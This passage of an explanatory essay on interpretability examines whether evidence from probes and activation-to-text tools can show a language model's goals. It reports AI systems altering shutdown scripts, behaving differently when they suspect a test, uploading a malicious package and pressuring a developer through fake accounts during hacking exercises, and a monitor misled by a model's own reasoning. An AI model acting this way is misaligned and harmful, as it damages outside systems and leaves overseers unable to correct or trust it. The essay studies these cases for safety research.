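This is an ordinary linear probe when ε = 0. Suppose the property is whether two coordinates, each +1 or −1, are equal, as in the example that explained the Othello result. With *u* = (1, 1), the squared term is 4 when they are equal and 0 when they differ, so the probe can separate the two cases only if ε is not zero. She would have to check on new prompts that the extra term does more than fit noise. If ε stays near zero, she has some evidence that linearity is adequate, but only against departures that a single squared term can capture.

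## What findings about a model's goals rest on

The researcher now has some reason to think her model recognises staged prompts and answers them more cautiously. A company deciding whether to release the model would also want to know why. The model might have a habit of caution when a prompt looks artificial, or it might be trying to pass the test so that the company will release it. The second explanation attributes a goal to the model, and her experiments so far can't distinguish it from the first.

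### From a correlation to a goal

A finding about activations can support claims of very different strength. Each claim in this table assumes something that the one above it does not:

| Claim | Applied to latent 8,102 | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| An activation correlates with a topic | The latent is more active on test prompts | The prompts are a fair sample of tests and everyday requests |
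| The model represents the topic | The latent carries the information that the user is testing the model | No accompanying property, such as format, explains the activity better |
| The model uses the representation | The model is more cautious because the latent is active | The pathway that an intervention reveals also operates when nobody intervenes |
| The model has a lasting goal | The model tries to pass tests | A single aim explains its behaviour across situations better than separate habits do |

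The last step, attributing a goal to the model, is the largest. A system with a goal changes its methods when circumstances change, while a habit stays the same even when it no longer helps. If some tests penalised needless refusals, a model with only a habit of caution would keep refusing, but a model trying to pass would answer more freely once it recognised such a test. The researcher has not tried this, so her results fit both a habit and a goal.

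A language model normally keeps no memory from one conversation to the next, so training would have to leave a lasting goal in the model's parameters, and that goal would have to guide the model in separate conversations on different subjects. An aim that comes only from the prompt, such as finding a password in a hacking exercise, ends with the conversation.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports the third claim but not the fourth. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with and without a line of code in the system prompt that indicated even numbers would earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without the line, but with it almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. Their Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into text, produced descriptions that referred to the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty"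 in these descriptions, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

This is good evidence that the model used information about the reward when it chose a number. But the behaviour was brittle and the reward appeared in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the model seeks rewards in other conversations.

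### Goals as inner states and goals as patterns

The evidence needed to establish the fourth claim depends on what a goal is. Fodor argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that to want something is to have an internal representation of it that plays a particular role in producing behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held instead that a system has a goal if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has the goal and acts sensibly to achieve it.

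Dennett's best-known example is a programmer's remark that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was true and useful, because it helped people predict the program's moves. But the program contained no rule or statement about bringing out the queen early. The tendency came from many other rules working together.

If goals are inner states, a researcher could in principle discover one by looking inside the model for a state that represents some outcome and steers the model towards it in many situations. Two models that have behaved identically so far could then turn out to have different goals. The researcher would also need a theory of what role a representation must play to count as a goal, because a model could represent "the company will release me" as something to bring about or merely as something likely to happen.

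If goals are patterns in behaviour, a model's complete pattern of behaviour determines which goals it has, whatever researchers find inside it. A search that finds no representation of a goal doesn't show that the goal is absent, just as a search of the chess program would have found nothing about queens. But researchers can observe behaviour only in the situations they test, and internal evidence can help them predict the rest. If the researcher found that her model's caution depends entirely on a detector for multiple-choice format, she could predict that it would be less cautious in a test that looks like casual chat.

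The two views disagree about a model that behaves well in every test while a probe indicates a hidden aim. On the first view, the researcher may have found a goal that has not yet affected anything. On the second, the model has the goal only if it would act on it in some circumstances, and the researcher has to say which. Asking for this prediction is sensible whichever view is right, since a company mainly needs to know what its model will do.

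### When a probe repeats the behavioural verdict

Suppose the researcher collects 1,000 answers, and reviewers label each one "deceptive" or "honest" by reading what the model wrote. She trains a probe on some of them, and it agrees with the reviewers about all the rest. It may seem that the model's internals have confirmed the reviewers' judgement. But let *G* be the hypothesis that the model was trying to deceive someone, *V* the reviewers' verdict and *R* the probe's reading. If the probe has learned only to reproduce the verdict, then

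P(*G* | *V* and *R*) = P(*G* | *V*)

and the reading adds nothing. Any mistakes that the reviewers made consistently, such as treating honest errors as lies, will reappear in the probe.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement but harder to interpret. If the probe and the reviewers disagree about 50 answers, the mistakes may be the reviewers' or the probe's. The researcher can find out only with evidence that neither the probe nor the reviewers used.

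A researcher can still learn something new from a probe trained on behaviour if she uses it to predict behaviour that has not yet been observed. Suppose two versions of a model both follow the rules while a monitor is running, and the probe gives a high reading for only one of them. If only that version breaks the rules when the prompt indicates that the monitor is off, the probe has correctly predicted a difference that nobody had seen, and this counts as evidence because the prediction could have failed.

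Internal evidence can also help researchers choose between two explanations of the same act. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, even though its instructions required it to report results accurately. It might have been misleading the user about the tool's output, or it might have relied on its own calculation.

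The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 before calling the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers took them as a sign that it had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributed to an output. In the graph, the earlier calculation influenced the answer more than the tool's result. Signs of deception well before the answer would have counted against their reading. This is only one transcript, but the behaviour alone would not have distinguished the two explanations.

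### An auditing game with a known answer

Researchers can judge how well an investigation identifies a model's goal if they gave the model that goal themselves. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during training. A model deliberately trained to have a flaw is called a model organism.

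Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were not, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The model also acted on the other five, which this further training had left out. This is the main evidence that it had acquired a general aim and not just 47 separate habits. If the model had not acted on those five, the result would have counted against a general aim.

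Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The difference may not be due to interpretability, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task relied crucially on the training data.

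They repeated the task with an AI agent as the auditor and varied its tools. The agent could find the root cause with only an NLA and the ability to talk to the model. In a typical success, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found a description that called this a known bias of reward models. An SAE trained on general text did not reliably help, because it had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work, an SAE had helped agents succeed only when its own training data included the invented documents.

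The NLA succeeded without such data, but it began as a copy of the model organism, so its information about the study may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations it was given. An auditor may not need to know which, since either source reveals that the model has learned about the study, but the difference matters for working out what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe.

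The scoring rule also limits what these successes show. An agent won if its report established that the model knew about its biases as a documented phenomenon. But someone who had read the Oxford study could know that reward models score chocolate highly without wanting high scores from them. The evidence that the model had this aim came from its training and the five extra preferences, not from the audit. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of biased behaviours that the agents found.

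### Awareness of being tested that a model does not mention

Anthropic ran into the problem of researchers' invented examples with a real model when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests, which made it hard to tell whether it behaved well in general or only when it suspected a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) opens with Anthropic's response as an example of useful interpretability work.

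Anthropic's researchers found directions that distinguished prompts about testing from other prompts, then pushed the model's activations away from those directions. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more often. According to the summary of *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk on the same work, this simple kind of steering was more effective than complex methods.

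The experiment suggests that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests partly because it recognised that they were tests. This reading assumes that the directions represent being tested rather than something broader, such as suspicion or the seriousness of a situation. The reading would have failed if the model had behaved just as well after steering, or if steering with random directions had worsened its behaviour as much.

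Even if the reading is correct, it does not show what the model was aiming at. Transformer reports that Anthropic's researchers settled on the benign explanation that the model, like a person, behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. But a model with a hidden aim would also misbehave more once it stopped recognising tests. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could keep the test-related activity suppressed and add a reminder of the model's ethical rules. If signs of a test work mainly as a reminder, this should restore the good behaviour. A model that was only waiting until nobody was looking would have less reason to change.

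Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for awareness of being tested that Opus 4.6 did not put into words. In one transcript of the blackmail scenario, the model could have used an affair to blackmail the person shutting it down. It did not, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's description of an activation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

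They checked this measure of awareness by comparing tests with real use, rewriting tests to look more realistic, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing. The measure moved in the expected direction each time, although some of the changes after rewriting were too small to distinguish from chance.

For the comparison with real use, they needed to know how often the NLA raises false alarms. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, both of them conversations about designing tests. They took about 5% as the noise level and found awareness above it in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. With a sample of only 50, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, which casts doubt on the weakest of the ten results but probably not on the strongest.

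The steering check is less independent than it looks because the researchers added the steering vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. If they ran the NLA on the steered activations, it may have detected the added vector. Its output would then have indicated more awareness even if the model's beliefs had stayed the same. The other two checks avoid this problem but cannot rule out that the NLA is responding to format.

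In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and the NLA found no sign of awareness even in tokens next to an explicit mention of testing. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a model does not suspect a test.

### Apparent self-preservation

Another finding from 2025 changed after researchers reworded the instructions. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, had given models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models altered the shutdown script so they could continue. This looked like an attempt at self-preservation, which would be an especially worrying lasting goal.

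In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated why models resisted being shut down while working on problems. They read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during the task and found that it focused on finishing the problems, which the model treated as its main job. When they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, stopped resisting.

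Attributing the models' resistance to unclear instructions assumes that a model with a strong drive to survive would still resist at least sometimes when the instructions were clear. None of the models did. If any had, unclear instructions would not have been a sufficient explanation. The models may still have a weak drive that gives way to a clear order, but their original behaviour is no longer evidence for it.

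The researchers settled this without examining any activations. Internal evidence might have misled them. A latent for "shutdown" would almost certainly have been active because the prompt mentioned a shutdown, and someone who expected self-preservation could have taken that as confirmation. Steering with that latent might also have changed the behaviour, since the models had to process the warning to act on it. The two explanations could only be distinguished by a test for which they predicted different results, and rewording the prompt was the easiest such test to run.

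### Investigating real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

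The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. In July, Anthropic treated these statements as facts about the model's internal state and concluded that it had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn this conclusion and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

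For the second assessment, Anthropic showed the evidence from the incident to other copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic regards this as biased reasoning. Part of the gap could be legitimate, because only the model in the incident had read a prompt that ruled out internet access. But that model never systematically tested whether the prompt was right.

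The researchers then edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package, adding signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue. It acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. When they added an unambiguous notice that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

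The model apparently continued as long as it had any doubt that its targets were real. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task. Neither of the simplest explanations fits both results. If the model had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that weakened this belief should have made it more careful. If it had been indifferent to whether its targets were real, the unambiguous notice should have made no difference.

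A further experiment suggests that the behaviour was less stable than a lasting goal would make it. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects the model continued partly because it had already started.

#### What the activations added

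Anthropic also looked for signs that the model doubted its own statements. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words expressing uncertainty, such as "perhaps", registered at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The NLA gave a "this is real" signal for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model referred to a simulation, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned whether the environment was real.

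The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLA gives the same signal in an exercise that really is simulated. For example, one description referred to a real payment page. The page was in fact real, and it may have looked to the model like the many payment pages in its training data, whether or not the model had any view about the exercise. If the signal were just as common in a true simulation, it would not indicate hidden doubt.

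When Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions, the NLA sometimes described it as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic offers a benign reading. The model was writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase may only describe the text. Anthropic reliably found such signals in 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless.

A second model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, was closer to a control. The researchers asked it whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway. The NLA reliably described 10 of the 210 as rationalising, and none of the answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that second group was only the 15 remaining answers, the comparison is weak evidence, because a tool that flagged both groups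 at the same rate (10 in 210) would still flag none of the 15 about 48% of the time.

The NLA's words may also come partly from its training, which begins with Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by replacing the guesses with implausible statements. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction is therefore no reason to accept a word such as "rationalising".

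Anthropic describes its interpretability results as inconclusive on their own and places more trust in the models' written reasoning and answers. The edited transcripts seem to provide the strongest evidence in the assessment, because they show what changed the models' actions. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company that it recognised as real, and its behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a banner prohibiting access reduced the share of runs in which it acted against the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

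#### Whether the models had goals of their own

Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. Such evidence would have included actions that did not help find the hidden data, or attempts to conceal what had happened. Two of the models also seemed willing to give up. When the researchers offered the internal research model a way to end the task without penalty, it accepted every time within four turns of losing its original target. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise and, when the command failed, tried seven more times.

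On Dennett's view, this is fairly direct evidence that the models were pursuing the exercise's goal rather than one of their own. It is weaker evidence on Fodor's view, because a model could have another goal that the exercise gave it no reason to act on. Anthropic's internal tools were not reliable enough to rule out such a goal.

The incidents also show that an observer can adopt a model's interpretation, so a monitor that relies on the model's own account is not an independent check on it. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it classified the actions as permitted based on the reasoning's references to a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

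Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also acted outside its instructions in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in nine of 43 runs, all with internet access deliberately switched on. In one case the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

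Measuring test awareness alone could not settle this disagreement, because awareness can affect behaviour in either direction. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better when it recognised a test. But when Anthropic recreated the hacking exercise in a simulation, two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly described the environment as fake. Since labelling a representation "the user is testing me" does not predict its effect on behaviour, researchers would have to suppress it in the newer models and see whether they behaved worse.

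### From model organisms to ordinary models

Among these cases, researchers knew the correct answer only in the auditing game, so it is the best available test of their methods. A method that fails on a model organism will probably fail on an ordinary model too, but success is weaker evidence, because researchers know things about a model organism that they would not know about any other model.

Findings about a model's goals rest partly on knowing where to look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias there. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer included individual biases but never the idea behind them. If the goal were unknown, researchers would have to search many layers and decide which of the conflicting descriptions to believe.

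Findings about a model's goals can also rest on knowing what the model was like before it acquired them. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a retrained model with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They tested the method on several kinds of model organism, including models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a trigger appears. If a goal developed gradually throughout training, there would be no clean earlier version to use for comparison.

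The invented documents also gave the auditors an unusual advantage because they described the model's aim in plain English. The model could learn the phrase "reward model biases" along with the behaviour, and an NLA could then produce that phrase. A goal that emerged from millions of rewarded answers might have no name in the training data. An NLA would then have to describe it in terms used for other things, and readers might not recognise the goal from that description.

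Finally, the auditors knew that they were looking for something concerning. If every audited model has a hidden aim, every alarm will be correct, so researchers also need to audit models without one to know how much to trust a positive result. Suppose that a method detects 80% of hidden aims and raises a false alarm for 5% of models without one. If 10 in 1,000 ordinary models have a hidden aim, the method will flag 8 of those 10 along with about 50 others, so only about 14% of its alarms will be correct.

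Model organisms are more informative about what training can cause. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of an attack in which OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat at tasks did so in 38% of runs. This shows that rewarding such cheating can lead to serious attacks, but not that it caused the incidents with Mythos 5, for which Anthropic found no single cause.

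### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

Nanda argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that neither behavioural tests nor interpretability can reliably establish whether an AI is safe. A deceptive model could fake good behaviour, which leads some people to argue that only interpretability can establish safety. But interpretability tools also make errors, and Nanda sees no sign that these will be easier to overcome than the problems with behavioural tests.

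Anthropic's interpretability team was similarly cautious on 3 December 2026. Lindsey reported that translating activations into text was proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

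The main reason to use these tools despite their errors is that the alternatives may be getting worse. Anthropic's investigators put the most trust in what models write about their own reasoning, but Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
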